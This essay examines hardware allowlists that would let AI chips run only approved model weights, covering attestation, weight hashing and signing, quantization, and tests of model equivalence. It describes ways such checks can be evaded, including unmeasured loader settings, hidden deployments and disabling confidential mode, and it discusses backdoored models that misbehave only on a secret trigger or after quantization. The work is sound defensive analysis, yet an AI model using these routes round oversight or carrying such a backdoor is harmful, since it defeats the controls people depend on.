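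Of these four, firmware looks like the best place for a check that has to reach many chips soon. The guarantee processor makes more sense for rivals who don't trust the manufacturer, if they can wait for it.

### What current chips support, and what it costs

Nvidia introduced confidential computing on GPUs with the H100 and kept it in the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* notes that on Blackwell, isolating memory and verifying code still depend on the CPU's trusted environment as well as the accelerator. Nvidia's attestation also requires data-centre hardware. According to *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), someone renting a consumer Blackwell card cannot use it.

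Gloria Z reports that Google has mentioned support for trusted environments on its own accelerators, called TPUs, in its design for private AI services. This is a privacy feature and doesn't imply that a TPU blocks any models. Huawei's check exists as the research prototype on the Ascend 910A.

Several groups have measured how much Nvidia's confidential mode slows a model down. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports a modest slowdown on the H100, which shrinks as inputs get longer and the GPU handles more requests at once. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) report a larger slowdown on a single H100 rented from Google Cloud. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, tested a server with eight B200s in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), and their results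 varied widely with the software.

| Source | Hardware | Work | Performance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | Nvidia H100 | Running language models | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One Nvidia H100 | Running Mistral-7B | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One Nvidia H100 | Running Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One to eight Nvidia B200s | Running models on well-configured software | About 1–3% |
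| Asad and Grunseid | One Nvidia B200 | Running Qwen3-8B on unmodified software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight Nvidia B200s | Training | 10–13% |
| Dhar and colleagues | Huawei Ascend 910A | Running two small models | 0.91% and 0.028% |

Wang and colleagues report gaps of 17.7 and 21.1 per cent, dividing by the slower speed, whereas the table divides by the normal speed, as Asad and Grunseid do. In the same tests, users waited 21.8 and 27.8 per cent longer for the first word of a reply, and the larger model reached its maximum load sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15 to 25 per cent more capacity as a starting point.

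Confidential mode hardly slows the arithmetic on the GPU. Asad and Grunseid traced most of the slowdown on a single GPU to communication with the host CPU. Each command the CPU sends takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In one test, a popular program for running models sent about 185 commands for each step of text it generated, which added roughly 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5 milliseconds. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording the commands once and replaying them as a single command. With several GPUs, the remaining slowdown comes mainly from encrypting the traffic between them, which is why training slows down more.

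Loading a model is much slower in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 gigabytes a second from host to GPU with it on and 51.6 with it off, so Heron would take about 4.6 seconds to load instead of 0.3. This hardly matters for a service that loads a model once and runs it for a week, but a researcher who switches between models all day would notice. Neither of the 2026 benchmarks measured how long attestation takes.

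These figures are for encryption and isolation. The table has none for an allowlist, which may well slow the model less. Heron's weights are public, so the chip doesn't need to hide them from the host, only to stop the host from changing them after the check. That would mean hashing the file once and locking the memory, which would add almost no time per word generated. Speed is therefore a weak objection to premise 1.

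### How a valid report can mislead

A report covers only what the hardware measured. Gloria Z considers gaps in the measurement perhaps the most likely way for such systems to fail, drawing on an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system by the security firm Trail of Bits. The auditors heavily emphasized incomplete measurement, including unmeasured settings that change what a program does without changing the program. Suppose Heron's loader has a start-up option to apply a second file of adjustments to the weights. If the measurement covers the loader and Heron's own file but not the option, the report will be identical whether or not the adjustments are applied, even though nobody has forged anything or broken the hash function. The same problem arises if the loader hashes the weights and then compresses them, because the chip then uses different numbers from the ones the loader hashed.

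The remedy is to measure the settings too. Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models in confidential virtual machines, includes the configuration file in what the hardware measures at launch. A small program runs first, enforces the configuration, collects reports from the attached GPUs and adds the results. This works for the settings the designers thought of, but AI software has many settings and changes often, so a verifier would have to keep reviewing new versions.

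A report can also be out of date. The fresh random number proves that the chip signed the report just now, but the measurements may date from when the machine started, perhaps weeks ago. Since then, someone could have exploited a flaw in the operating system to alter a program or swap one of its components. Even without an intruder, a measurement that includes a checking program doesn't prove that the program ran. Operators can reduce the risk of tampering by removing everything the model doesn't need, including remote login and tools for installing software. Huawei's prototype addresses part of the problem by blocking the host's access to the weights for as long as the model is loaded.

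A verifier could also test the chip while it runs. Gloria Z suggests giving it a deadline to complete a quick calculation that uses the weights of the approved model, Heron. A GPU that didn't already have the weights in its memory would miss the deadline because fetching them would take too long. A correct answer on time shows that Heron is in memory, but other models could be there too.

The same hardware may also be doing other work, such as running the second deployment that Gloria Z warns about. An attestation report usually describes one virtual machine, and the hardware isolates virtual machines from each other, so the one in the report can't detect another. She calls this a "gaping hole" in the plan.

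Her June 2026 figure for a hidden 1 per cent of a 10,000-GPU data centre comes from simple arithmetic. If each GPU performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the hidden share runs at 10¹⁷. To reach the draft treaty's threshold, it needs

10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days,

which Gloria Z rounds to about 100. This assumes the hidden hardware runs at full speed. At 40 per cent of full speed, which is more realistic for a large training run, it would take about 289 days.

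The gap is worse for an allowlist than this suggests, because running a finished model takes far less computing than training one. A language model needs roughly two operations per weight to produce a token (a word or part of a word), which comes to 1.6 × 10¹⁰ operations for Heron. The hidden 1 per cent could therefore in theory produce about 6 million tokens a second from the version without safeguards. Real systems fall well short of that rate, but even a hundredth of it would produce more than 60,000 tokens a second from the first day.

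Outside measurements can narrow the gap. Power use, network traffic and the chip's own counters give some indication of how hard the chip is working, and an operator who lied about the workload would have to keep all of them consistent. But the counters can leak private information about what users are doing. Gloria Z lists a tight limit on undeclared computing among the problems with no settled design.

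If the check sits in the firmware and applies to every set of weights loaded on the chip, it will block unapproved weights no matter which virtual machine loads them. The verifier then needs only proof from every chip in the building that the firmware with the check is in control, not a full list of what each chip is running. Current GPUs don't offer this, partly because confidential mode is optional. Gu and colleagues describe it as a stored setting that takes effect when the GPU next resets. The owner of an H100 can therefore obtain a valid report, turn the mode off, reset the GPU and run anything. An allowlist would have to apply in every mode, with no setting to turn it off.

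### An owner who can open the machine

Engineers designed confidential computing to protect customers who rent a machine but don't trust the company that runs it. An allowlist has to work even if the hardware's owner tries to bypass it, and the owner can keep the hardware in a private room for years. Commercial vendors promise only limited protection against such an owner. Gu and colleagues exclude sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe its connections, from the threat model for Nvidia's system, though they add that such attacks are difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Petrie and Aarne also note that Nvidia doesn't claim to resist sophisticated tampering.

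The CPU may be easier to attack than the GPU. All secrets pass through the CPU's confidential virtual machine before they reach the GPU, so anyone who compromises that machine also undermines the GPU's protection. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in both AMD's and Intel's versions. The manufacturers can fix many of these with updates, and a verifier can then refuse reports from hardware that hasn't been updated. An accelerator that did its own checking, as in Huawei's prototype, would not depend on the CPU.

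Independent assessments agree fairly closely that current hardware is probably not secure enough against sophisticated attackers. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, written with the most capable states in mind, finds that current accelerators fall short of its requirements and calls for tamper protection around both the processing cores and the memory. Petrie and Aarne think that attestation backed by today's trusted environments is probably not secure against a sophisticated actor with unrestricted physical access, but that it may still be good enough for domestic regulation because a company would find it difficult to hide a major effort to defeat it. Gloria Z describes current systems as "unacceptably vulnerable" for verifying a treaty, but thinks the problems are fixable.

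A stolen identity key would do more damage than a single broken chip. Anyone who extracts the key from one accelerator, or persuades the manufacturer to certify a false one, can sign reports of measurements that never took place. A verifier who kept a register of chips might notice the same identity in two places, but would not notice false reports from a single chip. An owner who never has to report to anyone doesn't need the key and only has to bypass the chip's refusal to run unapproved models.

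Enclosures that reveal tampering or disable the accelerator would help protect the chip from physical attacks. Another option is to derive the chip's secret key from the electrical properties of a mesh embedded in the casing, so that cutting the mesh destroys the key. This needs no battery, but generating the key can take seconds, which may be too slow to stop some attacks unless the device also has active sensors.

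Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the standard for the physical security of cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although an older IBM device was broken. All four are made to protect cryptographic keys, and an AI accelerator is harder to seal because it gives off so much heat. Gekker and colleagues add that the standard was not explicitly written with nation-states in mind. They cite 18 months to 4 years for protection that would resist nation-states, the same range Ansari gives for developing on-chip controls.

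## Identifying a model by the exact bits of its weights

A hash identifies one exact sequence of bytes, so if the weights in a chip's memory have Heron's hash, they are almost certainly the weights that the authority tested. Scher and Thiergart suggest a similar comparison for treaties, in which a country would show that it deploys the same code and weights that inspectors evaluated. But a hash doesn't show who trained a model, what it can do or how closely it resembles another model.

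A hash also covers only the bytes that went into it. A language model needs a tokenizer to cut text into the pieces it reads, a configuration file to describe its layers, and usually a template to arrange a conversation into one string of text. Changing any of these can change what the model does. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), publishers often sign only some files, such as the weights, and leave out templates and metadata. Signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs would stop the attack the paper studies, but this is rare on open model hubs.

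### How developers hash and sign models today

A large model usually comes as several files. Developers can list each file's name and hash in a manifest and sign the manifest. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends this over signing each file separately, which would require users to collect and check many signatures. To verify a model, a program checks the manifest's signature, hashes the files again and confirms that every hash matches the one in the manifest.

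For very large files, CoSAI suggests hashing portions separately. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, took 12.2 seconds to sign a 14-gigabyte model in an early benchmark. With the files split into 1-gigabyte shards and hashed in parallel on 48 virtual processors, signing took 2.1 seconds. On a machine with only two virtual processors, both methods took about two minutes.

A hash tree, or Merkle tree, combines the hashes of many shards into one. With four shards whose hashes are h₁ to h₄, the hash at the top, called the root, is

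root = H( H(h₁ ‖ h₂) ‖ H(h₃ ‖ h₄) )

Someone who has the third shard can check it against the root using only h₄ and H(h₁ ‖ h₂). For 140 shards, the check needs at most eight such hashes. Hash trees are already common in file storage. Hugging Face's *Xet documentation*, for example, describes a "Merkle database" format that helps the site avoid storing the same data twice.

Hash trees would be useful for an allowlist because the largest models don't fit on one accelerator. Each chip could check its own part of the model against a root that the authority had signed. But the chips would have to check every shard, because a random sample could miss an altered one. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, apply the standard result that if m of N units are altered, checking k of them at random finds an alteration with probability at most km/N. If one of 140 shards is altered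 and the chips check 14, they have a 10 per cent chance of detecting it.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a standard format for signing models called OpenSSF Model Signing. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that accompanies the model without modifying it. The file contains a list of the model's files and their hashes, space for future annotations, and a signature over the whole list. It can cover tokenizers, configuration files and datasets as well as weights.

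The accompanying software, Sigstore's *model_signing* library, hashes only files and shards of files, though its documentation says a program could in principle hash each tensor (an array of numbers in the model). Moving a tensor to another file therefore breaks the match, even if its numbers stay the same. The verifier also has to check the list of hashes as a whole. *Add in-toto format with hashes of shards as subjects*, a note on a change to the library's code, warns that a verifier that only looks up each hash in the list can miss a deleted file or two files with swapped names.

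Some large publishers have adopted the format. Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that since March 2025 the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype, developed with Google's model-sharing site Kaggle, that signs models automatically when their authors upload them. In October 2025 the AI company Cohere announced in *Securing AI supply chains* that it had introduced signing for all its Command models on Hugging Face. The library was still officially an alpha release that month.

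These signatures show which company or account published a file, and users can ignore them. For an allowlist, an authority would have to sign the manifest after testing the model, and the chip would have to check the signature. The file format could stay much the same.

### One bit in 140 gigabytes

Suppose Heron also comes in a version with 70 billion weights, each stored in 16 bits. Its size is

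70 × 10⁹ weights × 2 bytes = 140 × 10⁹ bytes = 140 GB.

Many models use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which has one bit for a number's sign, eight for its rough size and seven for its remaining digits. If one of Heron's weights is 0.5, flipping its last bit changes it to 0.50390625. In a unit with weights 0.5 and −0.2 and inputs 3 and 5, the output would rise from 0.5 to about 0.512. But a unit in a model this large adds up thousands of products, so a small change to one product has very little effect on the sum, and later rounding may remove that effect. Heron would almost certainly behave as before, but its hash would be completely different.

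Suppose someone chooses, for each of a model's 70 billion weights, whether to flip the last bit. This gives 2^(70 billion) possible files, a number with about 21 billion digits. There are only 2²⁵⁶ possible 256-bit hashes, so huge numbers of these files must share a hash, though nobody knows a practical way to find two that do. No authority could list all the variants, and a blocklist of every possible hash would ban every model.

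Flipping half the last bits at once disturbs a model more than flipping one. Liu and Tsai measured two related changes, though not this exact one, in a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights, compressed to roughly 4 bits each. In one test they compressed the same original twice, using software compiled with different settings. About 0.22 per cent of the weights differed between the two versions, typically by 1.4 per cent of the standard deviation of the weights in the same tensor. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 10.744 to 10.750, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

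The other test increased all the main scaling factors in the compressed model by the same percentage. A 0.5 per cent increase raised perplexity by 0.29 per cent, and a 1 per cent increase raised it by 0.98 per cent. At 2 per cent, perplexity exceeded a million and the model was useless.

Flipping the last bit of a bfloat16 weight changes it by 0.4 to 0.8 per cent, which is within the range that did little harm. Random flips should do even less harm, because some raise a weight and others lower it, and their effects partly cancel. This is an inference from one small model, and it doesn't hold for carefully chosen changes. In a separate experiment, Liu and Tsai selected small edits to one part of the model and changed its answer to two of three test prompts. An exact match rejects all of Heron's 2^(70 billion) variants, although most of them probably behave like Heron and a few may not.

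### Why a blocklist is weak and an allowlist is brittle

If the authority put the large Heron's hash on a blocklist, it would ban only one of those 2^(70 billion) files. It could find and ban another, but someone could make a new one in seconds. A blocklist of exact hashes can stop people from running a banned file by accident, but it can't stop someone who is deliberately trying to run the model.

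With an allowlist, the same change makes the chip refuse a harmless model, which is a safer way to fail. But the refusal blocks people who were not trying to evade anything, such as a hospital that has converted an approved model to run on cheaper hardware. Their complaints will put pressure on the authority and the chip's manufacturer to accept files that are only close to an approved one.

An exact-match allowlist is therefore strict but brittle. Loosening it to accept close matches would admit some files that nobody has tested, and how much this matters depends on how close a match must be. This brittleness is a frequent problem because people change the files all the time.

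### Routine changes that break the match

Some changes affect only how a file stores the weights. The number 0.5 is 0011111100000000 in bfloat16 and 0011100000000000 in float16, another common 16-bit format. Converting Heron from one format to the other changes the bits of nearly every weight, even where the value stays the same. Some values also change slightly, because the formats differ in range and precision.

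Splitting a file into shards changes its hash without changing any weights. Servers also split individual matrices across accelerators, and the split depends on the number of accelerators, so the part of a matrix that reaches one chip may not match any shard in the signed tree.

The software that prepares a model for a particular chip may rearrange it further. A matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) can be stored by rows, as 1, 2, 3, 4, or by columns, as 1, 3, 2, 4. Compilers may also pad matrices with zeros or join several together to make the arithmetic faster. These changes leave the model's outputs the same or nearly so, but they change the hash of the chip's memory.

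Quantization changes the numbers themselves. It stores each weight in fewer bits, often four, so that the model needs less memory. The software divides the weights into blocks and chooses a scale for each block. It then replaces each weight with a small whole number, called a code, so that

weight ≈ scale × code.

With a scale of 0.01, a weight of 0.0537 gets the code 5, which is decoded as 0.05. At 4 bits per weight, the large Heron would shrink from 140 GB to about 35 GB, plus storage for the scales.

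People who run models on their own computers usually download quantized files, often made by someone other than the original developer. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories for GGUF, a popular format. The 198 that contained usable files came from 61 publishers, and one offered a small model in 23 quantized versions. A chip that accepted only the developer's original file would refuse all of these files.

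Two people can get different files even when they quantize the same model with the same recipe. When a processor computes a × b + c, it may round after the multiplication and again after the addition, or only once at the end. The two results occasionally differ in the last digit, which can lead the software to choose a different scale for a block and then different codes. When Liu and Tsai quantized the same model on an Apple computer and a Linux computer, the files didn't match in three of the four formats they tested.

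Merging an adapter into a model also breaks the match. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that fine-tuning produces while leaving the original weights alone. For a matrix W with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67 million weights, the adapter might be two thin matrices B and A with 262,144 weights in total. The software then computes with W + BA instead of W. Merging saves that sum as the new matrix, which can change every weight in it. If the adapter stays in a separate file, W keeps its approved hash, so the chip would have to check the adapter as well. Unlike a change of format, an adapter is supposed to change what the model does, so deciding whether to accept one means deciding whether to approve a fine-tuned model.

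### Signing every build

The simplest fix is to sign each version that people need. Nvidia already does this for its own releases. Nvidia's *Model Signature Verification* explains that its packaged models come in several profiles for different hardware and number formats. Each profile uses files from a specific version in the catalogue, and users can download that version's signature. CoSAI likewise calls for a new signature whenever a developer fine-tunes, quantizes or otherwise alters a model.

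Signing each build separately keeps the match exact and suits a company that supplies a few builds to large data centres, but it works less well for everyone else. If an authority approved all 23 versions in the repository that Liu and Tsai examined, and each needed three layouts for different hardware, it would have to sign 69 builds of one small model. A software update that changed the layouts could require the authority to sign them all again.

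Signing a build also doesn't prove which model it was made from. A publisher can sign a tampered 4-bit Heron or a faithful one, and both signatures will be valid. The authority could test each build from scratch, but this would be expensive. If it tests only the original, it needs a way to verify that each build is a conversion of that original.

### Hashing a canonical form

Another solution is to agree on a standard way of writing down a model's weights, called a canonical form. It would specify the order of the tensors, their names and shapes, the number format and how padding is handled. The chip would hash the weights as if they were in this form, whatever layout it actually used. Sharding and rearrangement would then no longer change the hash, if the chip could reliably undo them.

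Gloria Z warns that a poorly designed scheme could give two very different models the same hash, without anyone breaking the hash function. This could happen, for example, if the scheme doesn't fully specify the order of the values, perhaps to keep a model's architecture secret. If a scheme sorted the weights before hashing them, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) would get the same hash as the one with rows (4, 3) and (2, 1), because both contain the numbers 1 to 4. But given the inputs 1 and 0, the first matrix produces 1 and 3, and the second produces 4 and 2. A scheme that recorded the order but not the shape would have a similar problem, since six numbers could be two rows of three or three rows of two.

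Hashing the 16-bit weights and quantizing them afterwards would let every quantized version of Heron pass, but it has the same flaw as a loader that compresses the weights after hashing them. The quantized weights would also depend on settings that the hash doesn't cover.

Even a careful canonical form has to handle special cases. Liu and Tsai found that two kinds of processor stored all-zero blocks with different codes, even though the codes stood for the same numbers. A rule that writes all such blocks the same way would fix this. But no such rule can make a 4-bit Heron match the 16-bit original, because their weights are different numbers. The authority would still need to approve each quantized version separately or accept weights within some distance of the approved ones.

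### Signing the conversion

The remaining fix is to approve the process that turns one file into another. Signing the conversion tool is not enough, because an approved tool will convert the stripped version of Heron as faithfully as the original, so the record has to link a particular input to a particular output. Sharif's individual draft, submitted to the IETF, proposes a chain of signed records of this kind, running from training data through fine-tuning and quantization to the model's outputs. Liu and Tsai point out that the draft identifies the quantization tool by its hash, and someone using a different kind of computer can't work out from a hash how to build an equivalent tool and check the result.

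Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantizes a model sign a manifest of everything that went into the process: the original weights, the recipe, any calibration data, the software and its settings, and other files such as the tokenizer. Independent parties could then repeat the conversion and publish whether they got the same file. Nobody could do this today from the published records alone. None of the 198 repositories fully recorded how the publisher had built the quantization software, though 19 named the release.

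They also tried to recreate some published 4-bit files from the publisher's own full-precision weights and calibration data, using the software release named on each model's page. They first used the standard recipe, then the publisher's actual recipe, which they read from the finished file. The table shows how many tensors matched exactly.

| Model | Tensors in the file | Standard recipe, Arm computer | Standard recipe, x86 computer | Publisher's recipe, x86 computer |
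|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 335 | 140 | 260 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 335 | 140 | 260 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 441 | 184 | 341 | 441 |
| Granite 4.2 3B | 363 | Not tested | 263 | 363 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 339 | 141 | 170 | 170 |

The publisher's recipe was enough for the first four models on the x86 computer. On the Arm computer, the three Qwen3.5 models also needed a compiler setting that stops the processor from combining a multiplication and an addition into one step. The Qwen2.5 file was made with an older release and never matched, even though its publisher had used the standard recipe.

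Another problem was the calibration data, which estimate how much each weight matters so that quantization can preserve the important ones more accurately. When Liu and Tsai recalculated these data for one model from the same text, none of the 186 sets of values exactly matched the originals. The typical difference was only about 0.0055 per cent, but using the new values changed 141 of the 335 tensors in the finished file. A publisher would therefore have to supply the exact calibration file.

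These problems look solvable for new files. The compiler setting had no measurable effect on quality in Liu and Tsai's test, though it was not the default in September 2026. If a conversion can't be repeated exactly, as may be true of some methods that run on GPUs, a trusted execution environment could attest to which program converted which weights. This would again require trusting hardware security, but only on the machines that do the converting.

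Even a perfect record of the conversion would not show that the converted model is safe. Liu and Tsai cite attacks that use a model built to behave normally at full precision and misbehave only after it is quantized, even when the quantization is done honestly. The original would pass the authority's tests, and every independent party who repeated the conversion would get exactly the same harmful file, so the authority would have to test the 4-bit Heron too.

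## When two sets of weights count as the same model

To accept anything looser than an exact match of hashes, a chip needs a rule for deciding when a changed file still counts as Heron. Under premise 2, that rule must let harmless variants through and keep harmful ones out. Four altered copies of the 8-billion-weight Heron show how hard this is:

- The reordered copy has the same units in each layer, listed in a different order, with the weights rearranged to match.
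- The quantized copy stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16.
- The fine-tuned copy has had a little further training, after which it answers dangerous requests that Heron refuses.
- The trigger copy behaves like Heron until a prompt contains a secret pattern, and then does something harmful.

A good rule would accept the reordered copy and a faithful quantized copy, and refuse the fine-tuned and trigger copies.

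There are at least five ways to define sameness. In the table, W and V are two sets of weights, and f_W(x) stands for the probabilities that the model with weights W assigns to the possible answers to a prompt x.

| Criterion | W and V count as the same model if |
|---|---|
| Exact equivalence | f_W(x) = f_V(x) for every prompt x |
| Equivalence within a tolerance | f_W(x) and f_V(x) differ by at most ε, either on every prompt or on average |
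| Test-set agreement | The models get the same results on a fixed list of prompts |
| Weight distance | The numbers in W and V differ by at most δ in total |
| Shared lineage | Somebody made one from the other, or both from a common ancestor |

Exact equivalence and equivalence within a tolerance are both kinds of functional equivalence, meaning they depend on how two models behave, regardless of how the weights produce that behavior.

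### Equal outputs on every prompt

Different weights can compute exactly the same function. For example, a small network might have two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden units, A = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and B = max(0, x₁ + x₂), and the output 2A + 3B. For the inputs 3 and 1, A is 2, B is 4 and the output is 16. If the file lists B before A and the output weights change from (2, 3) to (3, 2), the file is different but the output is the same for every input. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) describes the same symmetry in a type of layer that most language models use. A layer with 10,000 hidden units has 10,000! possible orderings, a number with more than 35,000 digits.

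Under exact equivalence, the reordered copy therefore counts as the same model as Heron. The fine-tuned and trigger copies do not, because each differs from Heron on at least one prompt. The quantized copy does not count either, because rounding the weights changes the probabilities slightly. These results would be tolerable, but no one can check exact equivalence in a large network.

The small network above is a ReLU network, in which each hidden unit replaces a negative sum with zero. Subtracting the output of one ReLU network from that of another gives a third ReLU network, which outputs zero for every input exactly when the first two are equivalent. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) uses this to show that equivalence can be checked efficiently for networks with one hidden layer, but that the problem is coNP-complete for networks with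 two or more. If two networks differ, it is easy to confirm this once an input that shows the difference has been found. But no known method can efficiently rule out a difference in every case, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

The proof converts a logical formula into a network that has a nonzero output for some input exactly when some combination of true and false values makes the formula true. Anyone who could quickly distinguish such networks from one that always outputs zero could also quickly determine whether a given formula can be made true. The problem can be hard even for very small networks. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (2025) constructs one with only three hidden units whose output is positive only if some numbers from a given list add up to exactly half the list's total. Deciding whether a network like this ever gives a positive output is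 NP-hard.

These results concern the worst case, and many actual pairs of networks are easier to compare. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) describes which weight changes leave the function unchanged for typical networks of one restricted shape, but finds that equivalence becomes coNP-hard without either restriction. The chip could recognize the reordered copy of Heron without a general test of equivalence. An honest publisher who reordered the weights could supply the ordering, and the chip could undo it and check the hash as usual. Sorting the units in each layer into a canonical order could also work, provided that every unit kept its own incoming and outgoing weights.

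### Identical weights, different outputs

Even the approved Heron doesn't always produce the same outputs. Computers store fractions with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals.

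According to Thinking Machines Lab, batching causes most of the variation in a model's answers to the same prompt. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects how the software splits up its sums. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and the answers diverge from there. The many parts of a GPU also work at once and finish in an unpredictable order, but this is not the main cause, because a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data gets identical results every time.

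*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt through a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers, even though the model was set to always pick its most probable token. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), 16 of 20 repeated runs on a GPU matched the first run token for token.

Engineers can remove much of this variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a setting for a widely used serving program that keeps the order of the sums the same whatever the batch size. *LLM-42* (2026) instead describes generating text at full speed, recomputing the tokens in a fixed order, and rolling back if any differ. But a different GPU or software version can still change the results. An evaluator who compares outputs across ordinary data centres therefore has to allow for some noise, and will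 miss any difference between models that is smaller than that noise.

### Outputs within a tolerance

Proving that two networks are equivalent is no easier when small differences are allowed. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) shows that proving two ReLU networks stay within ε of each other on every input is also coNP-complete. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) repairs a gap in an earlier proof of this kind and also considers top-1 equivalence, which only requires both networks to rank the same answer first. Top-1 equivalence needed a separate argument but is no easier to prove.

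Evaluators can give up certainty and sample instead. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, ask two models the same questions several times and test whether the answers come from the same distribution. Their best measure counts the positions at which two answers have the same token:

difference = (average matches within sample 1) + (average matches within sample 2) − 2 × (average matches between the samples)

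Suppose the reference model answers "the bank is large" and "the bank is old", and the other model answers "a bank was large" and "a bank was old". Each model's two answers have the same word in 3 positions. Pairing each answer from one model with each answer from the other gives four pairs, which match in 2, 1, 1 and 2 positions, an average of 1.5. The estimated difference is 3 + 3 − 2 × 1.5 = 3. If the two models were identical, the estimate would average zero over many samples.

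Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts that asked for continuations of Wikipedia text in five languages, with answers of up to 50 tokens. They set the test to raise a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. With 10 answers per prompt, it detected quantized and watermarked versions of five models with a median success rate of 77.4 per cent. It also detected fine-tuning of a Llama model more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the training data were code and the test prompts were Wikipedia text. In summer 2024 they tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's released weights.

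Karvonen and colleagues get a sharper test by having the provider and the verifier share the seed for the random numbers a model uses to choose its tokens. The verifier runs the provider's text through a trusted copy of the model and checks whether each token is the one that copy would have chosen. When the provider is honest, more than 98 per cent of tokens match. After 300 tokens, the method separates a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly. If the provider also sends compressed records of the model's internal activity, two tokens are enough. The method is less sensitive if the verifier has to accept several types of GPU. With one Qwen model, ordinary differences between two GPU types made a slight change in the sampling settings hard to detect.

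These tests work well for a customer checking whether a service is running the model it advertises. They are too sensitive for an allowlist, because they flag the quantized copy that the chip should accept. The authority could raise the tolerance until that copy passes, but the average difference between two models is weak evidence of which one is dangerous.

Suppose the quantized copy changes the probability of Heron's answers by 2 per cent on every prompt. Suppose the fine-tuned copy changes its answers completely, but only on the one prompt in a thousand that asks for something dangerous. Its average difference is

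0.001 × 100% + 0.999 × 0% = 0.1%,

which is a twentieth of the quantized copy's. A tolerance on every prompt, rather than on average, would catch the fine-tuned copy. But it might also refuse the quantized one, since there is probably some prompt on which rounding tips a close choice. An evaluator can do better by choosing prompts that ask for dangerous things, and this turns the comparison into a safety test.

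### What a test set can rule out

Suppose an evaluator sends a copy of Heron n independent prompts and sees nothing harmful. If harmful behaviour occurs on a fraction p of prompts, the chance of missing it every time is (1 − p)ⁿ. To bring that chance down to 5 per cent, the evaluator needs

n ≈ ln(20) / p ≈ 3 / p.

Ruling out a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand prompts takes about 3,000 test prompts, and ruling out one that occurs once in a million takes about 3 million. If Heron's users send 100 million prompts a day, a one-in-a-million behaviour will appear about 100 times a day. The test sizes assume that the test prompts resemble the ones people will send, so three million variations on the same question would show much less. They also assume that the evaluator recognises harmful behaviour whenever it appears.

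This isn't a serious obstacle for the fine-tuned copy. An evaluator who knows which requests Heron should refuse can make those requests, and a few hundred prompts would probably expose the change. But the evaluator doesn't know what to ask the trigger copy. Suppose the trigger is a particular sequence of five tokens, and the model has Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. A random five-token prompt matches the trigger with probability 1/128,256⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻²⁶. The evaluator would need about 10²⁶ prompts, which would take around three trillion years at a million prompts a second.

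An evaluator who has the weights can also look inside the model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that in some cases this won't help either. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor and keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application so that the classifier approves it.

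Their most general construction works for any classifier and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. The backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid signature, which nobody can forge without the key. Even someone who can query both the original classifier and the altered one has no practical way to find a single input on which they differ. An allowlist also depends on secure signatures, so its supporters can hardly reject the assumption. The proof covers only people who query the model, so it doesn't rule out finding the backdoor in the weights.

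A stronger result holds even against people who can see everything, including the weights and the training data. The company runs the proper training procedure on the proper data but tampers with the random numbers that the procedure uses. No efficient test can distinguish the tampered model from a clean one, assuming that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. One version relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and the other on the problem of finding a hidden cluster in a random network. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for two simple kinds of model, one of them a ReLU network with a single hidden layer, and not for language models.

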